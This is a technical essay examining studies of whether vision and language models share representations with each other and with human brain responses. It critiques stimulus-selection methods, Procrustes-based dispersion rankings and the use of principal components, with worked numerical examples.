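For vision, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Participants saw mostly different photographs, but they all saw a shared set of 1,000. The researchers selected three sets of 80 from these 1,000, using the same swapping method with seven vision models. All seven models predicted brain responses better on the high-agreement images than on the low-agreement ones.

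All seven models showed this effect, but their results are not seven independent replications. The search picked the high-agreement images because the seven models represent them in nearly the same way, so the models should all predict the brain about equally well on those images. It is more informative to count the three separate selections, one each from the old sentence recordings, the new sentences and the photographs. In each, the models predicted the brain better where they agreed more.

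The fourth experiment reversed the procedure. The researchers selected images by how well different people's brain responses agreed, then measured agreement between the vision models. Agreement between models was 1.798 on images with high agreement between people, compared with 1.695 on random images.

The increase is modest, but the selection used no models. It guaranteed only that people's brains would agree, and did not force the models to agree more.

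The researchers also found that 12 of the 80 images (15%) chosen by agreement between brains were in the high-agreement set chosen by models. Two random sets of 80 from 1,000 images would share six or seven on average, and would share 12 or more about 2% of the time. Brains and models therefore favour some of the same images, but 68 of the 80 are different.

Those 68 images are not enough to conclude that brains and models agree on different things, because the method scores whole sets, and many different sets of 80 may score almost equally well. Running the search twice on the same models from different random starts would give a baseline for the 15% overlap. If the two resulting sets shared 90% of their images, 15% would be a poor match between brains and models, but if they shared only 20%, it would be about as good a match as the method can show. The low overlap does mean that the two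 searches were not simply finding the same few dozen easy photographs.

### Other explanations for the drop

Noisier brain data would lower every model's score, since no model can predict noise. But in the 2023 study, the ceiling for the low-agreement sentences was similar to the one for Pereira2018, so the new recordings were about as reliable as the old ones.

Because the ceiling depends on similarity between participants, a normal ceiling means that different people's language areas responded consistently to these sentences. There was a shared response to predict, but none of the seven models predicted it well. Hosseini and colleagues describe such sentences as a "blind spot" of the models.

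A search for extremes can easily turn up fragments and typing errors, and some of the sentences that Golan's group altered to create disagreement were very odd. In this study, every sentence came from real text. Before scanning anyone, the researchers compared the distributions of several linguistic features in the selected sentences, in random sentences and in the whole pool, and the selected sentences were not outliers. The sets could still differ in features the researchers did not measure, and the preprint also uses human ratings to look for other differences.

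A harder problem is that the stimuli in a low-agreement set might be too similar to one another, like the animals-only test in the six-item example. If people's brains also responded to them all in nearly the same way, the differences between responses would be small compared with the noise, and the ceiling would drop. The normal ceiling in the 2023 study is evidence against this. But the sentences could still be close together in the models' representations while being well separated in the brain. Comparing the distances between selected stimuli with those between random ones, model by model, would test this directly. The 2023 study reports that the selected sentences were not outliers in the models' representations either, which is some reassurance, but stimuli can be close together without any of them being outliers.

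The same worry applies in reverse to the high-agreement sets, where it seems more serious. If the search had selected 40 photographs of faces and 40 of landscapes, that one contrast could produce high agreement, as the contrast between animals and vehicles did. The visual areas of the brain also separate faces from landscapes, so a regression would predict brain responses well too. This explanation is largely compatible with universality, because a distinction present in every system is a shared representation, but it would make the finding much less surprising. The fourth experiment does not rule it out, because a set with strong contrasts between categories would also raise the agreement between people.

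The regression itself could also cause the poor predictions for low-agreement stimuli. If researchers fit it on some of these stimuli and test it on the rest, poor predictions may only mean that the stimuli are bad for fitting. With 80 stimuli and models that have hundreds or thousands of units, the fit is fragile in any case. For the photographs in the preprint, the researchers addressed this by fitting the regression on 774 other images. They then tested the same fitted regression on all three sets, so any difference between the sets has to come from the test images.

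Finally, the search may have exploited quirks of the particular models in the pool. In terms of the earlier calculation, agreement in a selected set can be low for three reasons, and they have different consequences if universality is true:

| Why agreement is low | Pool models' match to the brain | Other models' match to the brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shared part is weaker for all systems | falls | falls |
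| The pool models' individual parts are larger | falls | unchanged |
| The pool models' individual parts happen to oppose one another | unchanged | unchanged |

The brain results changed, which would not have happened if the search had only found sets where the models' individual parts oppose one another. The selected sentences and images therefore differ in some way that matters outside comparisons within the pool. But a drop for the seven pool models alone is not enough to tell whether the stimuli are divisive for systems in general or only bring out the peculiarities of these models.

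Testing models that had no part in the selection would separate the two. The fourth experiment did this by selecting images with brain data and then testing seven vision models. The selection could not exploit any model's quirks, yet agreement between the models still rose. This suggests that the shared part is stronger for some images than for others. There is no such reversed experiment for language, so the evidence that low-agreement sentences produce low agreement in general is weaker.

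### How much universality this supports

The experiments do not equally support the universality hypothesis's two claims. One claim is that the brain does not share the peculiarities of individual models. On sentences and images chosen for low agreement between models, no language model kept its ability to predict brain responses, and all seven vision models predicted them less well. If one of these models had captured something about the brain that the others lacked, these inputs would have been a good chance to detect it.

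The low-agreement stimuli were not ideal for telling the models apart, however, because differences are hard to see when every model scores badly. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, add that a regression with many adjustable weights can hide important differences between models. A more rigid comparison on the same stimuli might have separated them.

Chen and Bonner (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They broke down the representations of many vision networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and scored each dimension by how widely it recurs in other networks. The most universal dimensions also best matched human fMRI responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Because they selected dimensions rather than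 images, a peculiar set of 80 images cannot explain the result.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tests a similar split against recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, in two macaques. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted the recordings significantly better than the model-specific half did, and it also better predicted people's judgments about objects. This agrees with the direction of Hosseini's results. But the finding that model-specific features predict the brain less well is weaker than the strict universality hypothesis, under which those features have no counterpart in the brain.

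The other claim, that models share with the brain whatever they share with one another, has known exceptions. Bosch and colleagues point out that most vision models with standard training rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. Similarly, Geirhos's group found that networks often misclassified the same images as one another, but not the same images as people.

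People's brains responded consistently to the low-agreement sentences, but the models did not capture those responses, so people share something there that the models lack. The gap between models and brains also appears with stimuli that were not selected for disagreement. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), vision models that match the brain better also match one another better, as universality predicts, but the median large model reaches only about 60% of the ceiling in two high-level visual areas. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, finds overall support for a representation common to brains and language models, but the support is uneven, and differences in stimuli between studies make it harder to interpret.

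Researchers disagree about why models and brains share representations, even where they do. On the Platonic view, they share the right way to represent the world, and differences between systems are mostly errors. Bosch and colleagues trace this idea in part to Hosseini's preprint and call it the "Anna Karenina scenario", after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. They think the conclusion is premature. Their alternative is named after *Umwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and its representations are not flawed versions of ours. On this account, two systems develop similar representations to the extent that they have similar constraints, such as their senses, their surroundings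 and what they need to do.

Vision models learn from photographs that people took of places where people live, often with labels that people chose, and language models learn from human writing. So if fourteen such models resemble the human brain through what they have in common, they may have converged on reality, or they may have learned the same human selection from it. The swapping experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because their stimuli are also human sentences and photographs. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports that further training to match human behaviour made eight of nine models more universal, and that they also became better at predicting the macaque recordings. This fits the second explanation rather well. A supporter of convergence could reply that human judgments carry information about the real structure of the world,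 so learning from them brings models closer to it.

Bosch and colleagues still cite the same preprint as evidence that careful selection of stimuli is a powerful way to tell systems apart, and they want researchers to compare a much wider range of models, including models of other species and of senses such as smell and echolocation. The swapping search could be used in those comparisons. Shared human data would be a less convincing explanation for the agreement if images selected by agreement between human brains also raised agreement among models that had learned from a very different environment. If the effect disappeared, the universality in these experiments would seem to come from people having built the models and trained them on human material.

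## Ranking images by how much vision models disagree

The swapping search scores whole sets of stimuli, so it cannot show how much models disagree on any single image. In a paper listed on the site of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hosseini and colleagues turned to scoring each image separately. They ranked images by how much four vision models differ on them, then asked whether the ranking predicts how well vision models align with language models that read the images' captions. This alignment played no part in the ranking.

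### Fitting four models to one average

Ordinary Procrustes alignment rotates one model's representations onto another's, so aligning four models requires choosing a target. If one model were the target, it would fit itself perfectly on every image, and the scores would only measure how far the other three are from it. *Generalized Procrustes Analysis* (Gower, 1975) proposed fitting every configuration, here each model's representations, to their common average, which Gower called a consensus.

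Food scientists use the method to compare panels of tasters who describe the same products in their own words. One taster's "sharp" may match no single word on another's list, much as a unit in one network has no counterpart in the next. The version for neural networks goes like this:

1. For each model, make a table with one row per image and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean. This centres the cloud of points on zero.
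2. Add columns of zeros to the narrower tables until all are equally wide. The distances between images stay the same.
3. Divide each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Otherwise a model with large activations would dominate the average.
4. Take a first guess at the consensus, such as the plain average of the tables.
5. Rotate or reflect each table to fit the consensus as closely as possible.
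6. Average the rotated tables to get a new consensus, and return to step 5 until the consensus stops changing.

In symbols, let $X_m$ be the prepared table of model $m$, $Q_m$ its rotation and $C$ the consensus. The procedure looks for the smallest value of

$$\sum_{m=1}^{4} \|X_m Q_m - C\|_F^2 \qquad \text{with } Q_m^\top Q_m = I$$

The loop is necessary because the best rotations depend on the consensus and the consensus depends on the rotations. For a fixed consensus $C$, the best rotation is $Q_m = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition (a standard matrix factorization) of $X_m^\top C$. For fixed rotations, the best consensus is the average of the rotated representations. Neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure converges, although it may reach a local minimum rather than the best possible fit. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison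 of neural representations* uses the same loop and stops once the consensus changes by less than a set fraction of its own size.

Rotations in many dimensions are flexible enough to make unrelated data look similar. If two unrelated clouds of 1,024 random points each spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, the best rotation brings the correlation between them to about 0.75. With 100 dimensions it is still about 0.26. Real representations have most of their variance in relatively few directions, so the problem is milder for them, but using the same images to find the rotations and score the fit will still make models look more alike than they are. *Barycentric alignment* avoids this by learning the rotations on one set of stimuli and scoring another. Hosseini's ranking uses the same images for both, which affects the size of the leftover mismatches more than their order, because the extra fit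 benefits all the images to some degree.

### From leftover mismatches to a ranking

After alignment, every image has one point per model and one consensus point. The residual of model $m$ on image $i$ is the distance between the two:

$$r_{im} = \|x_i^{(m)} Q_m - c_i\|$$

where $x_i^{(m)}$ is the image's row in the model's table and $c_i$ its row in the consensus. The mean dispersion of the image is the average of its four residuals:

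$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} r_{im}$$

Low dispersion means that all four models put the image in nearly the same place relative to the rest.

As an example, suppose four models have a single unit each and represent three images:

| | Photo of a harbour | Painting of a harbour | Painting of a horse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Model C | 6 | 9 | 15 |
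| Model D | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Models A, B and C place the painted harbour nearer to the photographed one, so they group the images by subject. Model D places the two paintings closer together. The raw numbers hide how similar A, B and C are. Centring turns A and C into the same three numbers (−4, −1, 5), and rescaling does the same for B. Model D runs in the opposite direction, and the alignment fixes that by flipping it, which is the only rotation or reflection available with one unit. The result is:

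| | Photo of a harbour | Painting of a harbour | Painting of a horse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C after alignment | −0.62 | −0.15 | 0.77 |
| D after alignment | −0.77 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Consensus | −0.66 | −0.08 | 0.73 |
| Residual of A, B and C | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Residual of D | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Mean dispersion | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The painted harbour is the most dispersed image, as it should be, because it is the one the models place differently.

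The other two images do not score zero, even though they are equally far apart in every model once the scales match. When the painted harbour moves, the average of the three images moves too, and centring then shifts the other two. Each image's score therefore depends somewhat on the rest of the collection. With 1,024 images instead of three, any one image has little effect on the average, so the score depends much less on the other images than it does in the swapping search. A fixed order also makes it possible to remove the top or bottom of the list and see the effect.

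### Testing the ranking on language models

Hosseini and colleagues ranked the 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia that Huh's group had used. Their four vision models are all transformers, with different training objectives:

- MAE learned to fill in hidden patches of images.
- DINOv2 learned, without labels, to represent different crops of an image in similar ways.
- CLIP learned to match images with their captions.
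- The fourth model is a copy of CLIP with further training in classifying images.

The researchers chose sets of images with low dispersion and high dispersion, plus a random set for comparison. They measured alignment between the vision models and 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families on each set. They used CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of near neighbours, with ten neighbours. There is precedent for using a local score in work by Huh and colleagues, who varied the number of neighbours in CKNNA. Better language models clearly tended to align more with vision models when the neighbourhoods were small, but this tendency faded when they were large.

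Alignment with language models was significantly higher on the low-dispersion images, up to twice as high, for instance, with DINOv2 as the vision model. The pattern also held for other pairings of vision and language models.

"Up to" means the factor of two describes the strongest cases, not a typical one. The paper's text does not include exact scores or the number of images in each set, which makes the doubling harder to interpret. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 would still leave most of the structure unshared, but a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 would mean near agreement on the selected images.

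Keeping fewer images from each end of the ranking can make the two sets differ more in dispersion. If dispersion followed a bell curve, the most and least dispersed quarters of the images would differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the most and least dispersed tenths by about 3.5. A researcher who keeps fewer images should therefore expect a larger ratio between the two sets' alignment scores, even with the same models. Plotting alignment against dispersion across the whole ranking would be more useful than reporting one ratio between its ends.

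Like the seven models in the brain studies, the 48 pairings of vision and language models are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same images, ranking and captions. If the low-dispersion images happened to have unusually clear captions, measured agreement with the vision models would be higher for all 12 language models.

### Removing a quarter of the images

Alignment with language models was higher than on the full set when Hosseini and colleagues removed the 25% of images with the highest dispersion, and lower when they removed the 25% with the lowest. Each test kept three quarters of the images, so the effect does not depend on comparing two small, unusual groups.

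Each trimmed set has 768 images. The two sets share the 512 images in the middle half of the ranking and differ only in the other 256. Because the sets are the same size, size cannot explain why one scores higher than the other.

The full set is a less suitable reference because it has 1,024 images, and neighbour scores tend to be higher on smaller collections. Koepke and colleagues found that DINOv2 and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, but 0.8% among 15 million. Two models may share a neighbour in a small collection because it contains no closer match for either. With more items available, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. This evidence is indirect, since Koepke's group used the mutual nearest-neighbour score instead of CKNNA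 and studied no collection smaller than 1,024.

If CKNNA behaves in the same way, removing any 256 images should raise the score a little. This could explain part of the rise after removing the most dispersed images. It would also have partly offset the fall after removing the least dispersed images, so the true effect of losing those images would be larger than the measured fall.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose alignment were a simple average over images, and the four quarters of the ranking scored 0.20, 0.167, 0.133 and 0.10, from the least dispersed to the most. The average is 0.15. Removing the most dispersed quarter raises it to 0.167, and removing the least dispersed quarter lowers it to 0.133, a change of 11% either way. Koepke's two scores imply that the overlap falls by roughly a fifth each time the collection doubles. If the same rate held below 1,024, shrinking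 the collection to 768 would raise the score by about 9%. The two trimmed sets would then come out 21% above the full set and 3% below it:

| | Effect of dispersion alone | With a 9% boost from smaller size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most dispersed quarter removed | +11% | +21% |
| Least dispersed quarter removed | −11% | −3% |

So a size effect could account for nearly half of the rise and hide most of the fall. These percentages are only illustrative, because CKNNA is not a simple average and the inputs are invented. Even so, the observed fall may be more impressive than it looks. Repeatedly removing 256 images at random and measuring the average change would provide a simple, useful baseline.

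Small samples can also inflate such scores through the choice of layers. Huh and colleagues compared many pairs of layers for each pair of models and kept the highest score. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, and scores are noisier with fewer images, so any study that follows this convention inflates its scores further on small sets. The inflation should be similar for the two sets of 768, which is another reason to compare them with each other.

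Equal numbers do not guarantee that the trimmed sets are equally spread out, however. This matters because of the way the ranking measures disagreement.

### Images with long vectors

The residual is a distance that is not corrected for how far the image lies from the centre of the cloud. If two models place an image in slightly different directions from the centre, the residual is larger the farther out the image lies.

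This can be made exact for the average of the squared residuals, which is close enough to mean dispersion to show the problem. Suppose all four models give an image a vector of length $\ell$, and the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors is $\bar{c}$, where 1 means that they all point the same way. Then

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} r_{im}^2 = \frac{3}{4}\,\ell^2\,(1-\bar{c})$$

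The factor $1-\bar{c}$ is disagreement in the ordinary sense. The factor $\ell^2$ only records how far the image lies from the average image. With 1,024 images and tables scaled to size one, a typical $\ell$ is about 1/32, or 0.031. Compare an image nearer the centre than that with one farther out:

| | Vector length | Average cosine | Root-mean-square residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image near the centre | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
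| Image far from the centre | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.019 |

The models agree much more about the direction of the distant image than about that of the other image, but the distant image has the higher dispersion. Ranking by dispersion would therefore treat it as the more disputed of the two.

It is hard to say whether this would shrink or exaggerate the main result. Images far from the centre may belong to distinctive groups, such as maps or coats of arms. Vision and language models should both recognise those groups, so moving such images into the high-dispersion set would raise alignment there and shrink the reported difference. But an image can also be far from the centre because it resembles nothing else in the collection. Its nearest neighbours would then be nearly arbitrary in every model, which would lower alignment in the high-dispersion set and exaggerate the difference. Removing distant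 images also leaves a set whose representations are closer together, which changes CKNNA even if every model represents the remaining images exactly as before.

Huh and colleagues scaled every vector to length one before looking for neighbours. Doing the same before Procrustes alignment does not solve the problem, because the alignment subtracts the average vector. An image close to the average direction then ends up with a short vector, and an unusual image with a long one.

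*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* instead scores each stimulus by the average cosine, $\bar{c}$, which ignores vector length. When an image is very close to the centre, a tiny shift can reverse the direction of its vector, so cosine similarity can exaggerate disagreement over unremarkable images. It also misses cases where an image is far from the centre in one model and near it in another, as long as the directions match. Neither measure is clearly right, so the safest images to call disputed would be those that rank as disputed on both. The correlation between dispersion and vector length would show how serious the length problem is in this collection.

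### The vision models choose their own test

Hosseini's group used the same four vision models to define the consensus and then to measure alignment with language. For example, they compared DINOv2 with language models on images chosen partly because DINOv2 represents them similarly to the other vision models.

The main problem is that the selection favours images on which DINOv2 has few peculiarities, not that DINOv2 is included in the average. With four models, DINOv2 makes up one quarter of the consensus, so once the rotations are fixed, its residual is always exactly three quarters of its distance from the average of the other three. Including DINOv2 therefore shrinks its residual by the same factor on every image and leaves the order of the images unchanged.

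In the earlier calculation with shared and individual parts, every model's match to the brain doubled when agreement between the models rose from 0.16 to 0.64, even though the brain was no closer to the shared part. Alignment with a language model could double in the same way if the language model resembles only what the vision models share. The whole increase would occur because the vision models' individual parts are smaller on the selected images, and ranking by dispersion is meant to identify such images.

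Such a doubling would still be informative, because it requires language models to resemble what the vision models share rather than what is peculiar to each. But it would not show that other vision models also agree more on these images. The ranking uses only four models, two of them versions of CLIP, so it may reflect peculiarities of those four. A better test would use a vision model that was not used to make the ranking.

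### What leaving out the language models achieves

The main strength of the design is that the ranking used no captions or language model representations. If the way vision models arrange images were unrelated to the way language models arrange captions, sorting the images by dispersion could not have produced a reliable difference between the sets. The difference therefore means that disagreement among vision models carries information about where vision and language models agree.

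Although the ranking doesn't use language models, it could predict alignment with them for uninteresting reasons. Low-dispersion images may be simple scenes with simple captions, or they may fall into a few obvious groups that any competent model separates. In either case, the set of images would explain the result more than any deep similarity between the models.

Language has some influence on the selection, because half of the models in the pool have had some contact with text. CLIP learned from captions, and its fine-tuned copy started from what CLIP had learned. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models align better with language models than other vision models do, and that this advantage shrinks after fine-tuning on image classification. An image gets low dispersion only if MAE and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, place it about where the two CLIP models do.

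The ranking therefore already selects, to some extent, for agreement between vision and language. If CLIP's arrangement of images is partly linguistic, DINOv2 should also resemble a language model on the images where it resembles CLIP. This might partly explain why the doubling appears with DINOv2, which was trained without captions. It would be easy to check by ranking the images again using only vision models trained without text. If the new ranking separated the language models' scores as well as the old one did, CLIP's training would not be the explanation.

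## Selecting by a principal component instead: how independent is the second criterion?

Hosseini and colleagues also ranked the images in a second way, but with the same four vision models, including both versions of CLIP. They were concerned that one unusual model can raise an image's mean dispersion on its own, so they applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the table of residuals, which has a row for each of the 1,024 images and a column for each model. PCA is a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in a table of numbers. Hosseini and colleagues then selected images by their scores on the first principal component, PC1.

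For all four vision models, the low-dispersion images chosen by PC1 again aligned better with language models than the high-dispersion ones did. The paper calls PC1 the more robust measure and the effect "robust to stimulus selection criteria". But a second criterion adds little evidence if it picks nearly the same images as the first, and there are good reasons to expect that here.

### Two weighted sums of the same residuals

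In the disagreement space, each image is a point with four coordinates, one residual per model. PC1 is the direction in which this cloud of points spreads out most, and an image's score is its position along that direction:

$$s_i = \sum_{m=1}^{4} a_m\,(r_{im} - \bar{r}_m)$$

Here $r_{im}$ is the residual of model $m$ on image $i$, and $\bar{r}_m$ is that model's average residual over all images. The weights $a_m$ are known as loadings. PCA picks the loadings that give the scores the largest possible variance, with the condition that their squares add up to 1. (Without the condition, larger weights would always win.)

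Mean dispersion is also a weighted sum of the four residuals, with every weight equal to one quarter. The two criteria can therefore rank images differently only if the principal component's loadings are unequal.

Suppose that the residuals of all four models have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of models has the same positive correlation $\rho$. The variance of the scores is then

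$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \sigma^2\Big[(1-\rho) + \rho\,\Big(\sum_m a_m\Big)^2\Big]$$

Only the sum of the loadings matters, and the variance is largest when that sum is as far from zero as possible. For four numbers whose squares add up to 1, this happens when they are all equal, at 0.5 each. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

$$s_i = 2\,(\delta_i - \bar{\delta})$$

where $\delta_i$ is the image's mean dispersion and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average over all images. So PC1 ranks the images in exactly the same order as the mean. Selecting by PC1 would return the same sets, and repeating the alignment test would return the same numbers.

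PC1 accounts for a share $(1+3\rho)/4$ of the total variance in this case, or 47.5% when the correlation is 0.3. PC1 is the average here, so a share below half doesn't mean that it captures something more specific.

Real residuals will not have equal variances and correlations, but the rankings can stay close when these differ. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), for example, applies PCA to the standardised returns of a group of biotech stocks and reports an average correlation of only 0.11 between the stocks, with loadings from 0.09 to 0.27. PC1 explains 15% of the variance, yet it correlates at 0.99 with the plain average of the stocks.

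The choice of weights often matters little, even when the weights don't come from PCA. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies a theorem by Wilks to composite scores like those used in selection systems and tests. Under common conditions, almost any two weighted sums of the same variables correlate highly, so the rank order barely changes. For example, if four equally variable residuals correlate at 0.3 with one another, a composite that weights them by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 correlates at 0.86 with one that uses the same weights in reverse order.

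### When one model has much larger residuals

The argument that PC1 is robust is about an outlying model, so the equal-variance case doesn't test it fairly. Suppose instead that one model's residuals have a standard deviation of 3 and those of the other three have a standard deviation of 1, with all correlations still at 0.3. The outlying model now has nine times the variance of each of the others. PC1 is the direction of greatest variance, so its loading is 0.98 on the outlying model and 0.11 on each of the others.

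| Standard deviation of the odd model | Variance explained by PC1 | Correlation of PC1 with the odd model | Correlation of the mean with the odd model | Correlation of PC1 with the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.5% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 53% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In the last row, PC1 is practically the residual of a single model. The mean is also skewed towards that model, but less. The average residual of the other three models correlates at 0.78 with the mean but only 0.48 with PC1. On this data, PC1 is therefore more sensitive to an outlying model than the mean is, which is the opposite of what Hosseini and colleagues wanted.

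The two criteria still correlate at 0.92. If the scores follow a bell curve, the most dispersed quarters by PC1 and by the mean share about 80% of their images. A researcher who selected images both ways would probably see the same gap each time and could conclude that no single model was responsible for it, even though one model almost entirely determined the PC1 ranking.

A ratio of 3 to 1 is plausible. In the three-image example with the harbours and the horse, models A, B and C agreed perfectly, and model D's residuals were three times theirs. When the models have no other deviations, as in that example, the four residuals rise and fall together, so PC1 and the mean give the same ranking. The table shows what can happen when each model also has its own deviations.

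PC1 can work as intended in the paper. Suppose all four models have equal variances, but the residuals of one are unrelated to those of the others, which still correlate at 0.3. PC1 then gives the unrelated model a loading of zero, while the mean still includes it. But this protection fails once the unrelated model's standard deviation exceeds about 1.26 times that of the others. Its variance is then larger than that of any combination of the other three, so PC1 ranks the images by that model alone.

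The usual remedy for unequal variances is to standardise, dividing each column by its standard deviation before running PCA. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, recommend this mainly for variables with different units, such as lengths and weights. Residuals all have the same unit, so PCA on the raw columns is a legitimate choice. But using raw columns gives differences in scale more influence, as *EWMA Principal Eigenportfolios of Equity Returns* (2026) notes about stock returns, and a model with unusually large residuals differs from the others in scale. In the example with a standard deviation of 3, standardising makes all four loadings equal again. PC1 then becomes the plain average of the standardised residuals, a sensible measure that can be computed without PCA.

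Outlying images can cause the same trouble as an outlying model. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that PCA is inherently sensitive to outliers, and statisticians have developed robust versions for this reason. Suppose one model misplaces ten of the 1,024 images so badly that their residuals lie 10 standard deviations above its average. Those ten images raise the model's standard deviation from 1 to about 1.4, enough to pull PC1 noticeably towards that model. With four models, a simpler way than robust PCA to limit any one model's influence is to take the median residual for each image, which is the average of the two middle values.

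### Which end of PC1 is high dispersion?

Larger values of mean dispersion indicate more disagreement, but the sign of PC1 is arbitrary because multiplying all the loadings by −1 leaves the variance of the scores unchanged.

The sign of a component depends on the software. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) ran two standard MATLAB commands on the same small table, and the commands gave opposite signs for each of the first three components. They also repeatedly analyzed random subsets of a collection of face photographs. The components look like blurry faces, and some turned into their photographic negatives from one run to the next.

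In a study of dispersion, flipping a component's sign would swap the low-dispersion and high-dispersion sets and reverse the finding. Bro and colleagues propose choosing each component's sign so that it points the same way as most of the data. For residuals, choosing the sign that makes PC1 scores rise with mean dispersion is enough. Choosing the sign by checking which end aligns better with language models would be a mistake, because that would fix the direction of the result in advance.

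The pattern of signs among the loadings matters more than the overall sign. In one example, Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component's loadings all have the same sign, so it measures overall tooth size. The second component has negative loadings for the three length measurements and positive loadings for the six height and width measurements, so it measures shape. A large tooth and a small one can have the same score on it if their proportions match.

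The same reading applies to residuals. If all four loadings are positive, a high score means that the models scatter widely on the image. If the loadings were 0.5 for MAE and DINOv2 and −0.5 for the two versions of CLIP, PC1 would be a contrast between two groups of models. An image on which every residual is 2 above its average would score 0, the same as an image with average residuals, whereas an image on which MAE and DINOv2 are 2 above average and the CLIP models 2 below would score 4. It would be wrong to call the two ends of that ranking "high dispersion" and "low dispersion".

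Such a contrast cannot be the first principal component (PC1) if all the correlations between the models' residuals are positive. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for Positively Correlated Assets* (2025) gives the reason, a classical theorem by Perron and Frobenius that the leading component of a matrix with only positive entries has loadings of one sign. Positive correlations are likely here because the four models' displacements from the consensus add up to zero on every image, so no model can move far from the consensus without increasing at least some of the other residuals. PC1 in this study is therefore probably an overall measure of dispersion, but confirming this would require the loadings.

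### What the paper would need to report

A reader could judge how much the PC1 result adds from four pieces of information:

- the loadings, which reveal whether PC1 is an average, a single model or a contrast
- the share of variance that PC1 explains
- whether the researchers standardised the columns
- how many images the sets chosen by PC1 share with the sets chosen by the mean

The paper gives none of these in its text or captions. Scaling each model's table of representations before alignment does not equalise the columns of residuals, because models can still differ in how well they fit the consensus and in how much that fit varies between images.

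The overlap would be the easiest to interpret. Two unrelated selections of a quarter of the images would share about 64 of their 256 images. The second experiment would nearly repeat the first if the PC1 and mean selections shared 250 images, but it would be a real test if they shared 100.

PC1's share of variance is informative only when read with its loadings. In the table, the share rises from 47.5% to 78% as PC1 changes from an average of four models to a copy of one, so a high share does not rule out outlying models.

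If the loadings showed that one model, say MAE, dominates PC1, the finding would mean something different. The PC1 experiment would then show that the other vision models align poorly with language on images where MAE departs from the consensus. That might be more surprising than the result for the mean, because the residuals of DINOv2 and CLIP would have had little direct influence on the selection. But it would be a finding about MAE, and hard to describe as the same effect under a more robust criterion.

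None of this suggests that the gap is false. If it had disappeared under PC1, that would have suggested that the result depended on the exact weights. But the fact that it still appears is only weak evidence for it, because switching to PC1 probably left most of the selected images in place.

### Predicting a model that was left out

A supplementary analysis in the same paper is a much better test. Hosseini and colleagues left out each of the four vision models in turn, computed a new consensus from the other three, and measured each image's dispersion among them. They then fitted the left-out model to the consensus and measured how far it deviated on each image. If dispersion depended only on the particular models in the pool, it would not predict how far a new model deviates.

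It does predict this to some degree. The correlations were positive for all four models:

| Left-out model | Correlation | Variance explained | Expected difference between extreme quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE | 0.33 | 11% | 0.8 SD |
| DINOv2 | 0.21 | 4% | 0.5 SD |
| CLIP | 0.43 | 18% | 1.1 SD |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 7% | 0.7 SD |

The last column gives the expected difference in the left-out model's deviation between the most and least dispersed quarters of the images, in standard deviations (SD). This calculation assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

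All four correlations are highly significant, but with 1,024 images any correlation above about 0.10 would be, so their size matters more. They are of limited use for a single image. If an image is in the more disputed half for three models, a guess that the fourth also deviates more than usual would be right between 57% and 64% of the time. For sets of hundreds of images, the differences of half to one standard deviation are large enough to affect an average.

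The correlations, which average 0.31, also allow a rough estimate of how much of this disagreement comes from the images. If all the models were equally related, the deviations of any two would correlate at about 0.21. A larger pool would make dispersion a less noisy guide to a new model, but even with hundreds of models the correlation would level off near 0.46. On this estimate, about a fifth of the variation in one model's deviations is common to vision models of this kind, and the rest is particular to that model. The positive correlations support the paper's reading that dispersion reflects a property shared across model families, but the paper leaves out how small the shared part seems to be.

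Having a close relative in the pool does not by itself explain which models are easiest to predict. CLIP is the easiest of the four, and its pool includes its fine-tuned copy. But the fine-tuned copy is much harder to predict (0.26) even though its pool includes CLIP, and MAE reaches 0.33 with no close relative among the other three.

The low values for DINOv2 and fine-tuned CLIP matter because the paper reports the doubling of alignment with language for these two models. The main experiment ranked images by all four residuals, including the tested model's own. Under the same assumption of equally related models, a four-model mean would correlate at about 0.64 with the deviation of one of its members, about twice the average for a model left out. The doubling might therefore depend largely on removing images that DINOv2 itself represents unusually.

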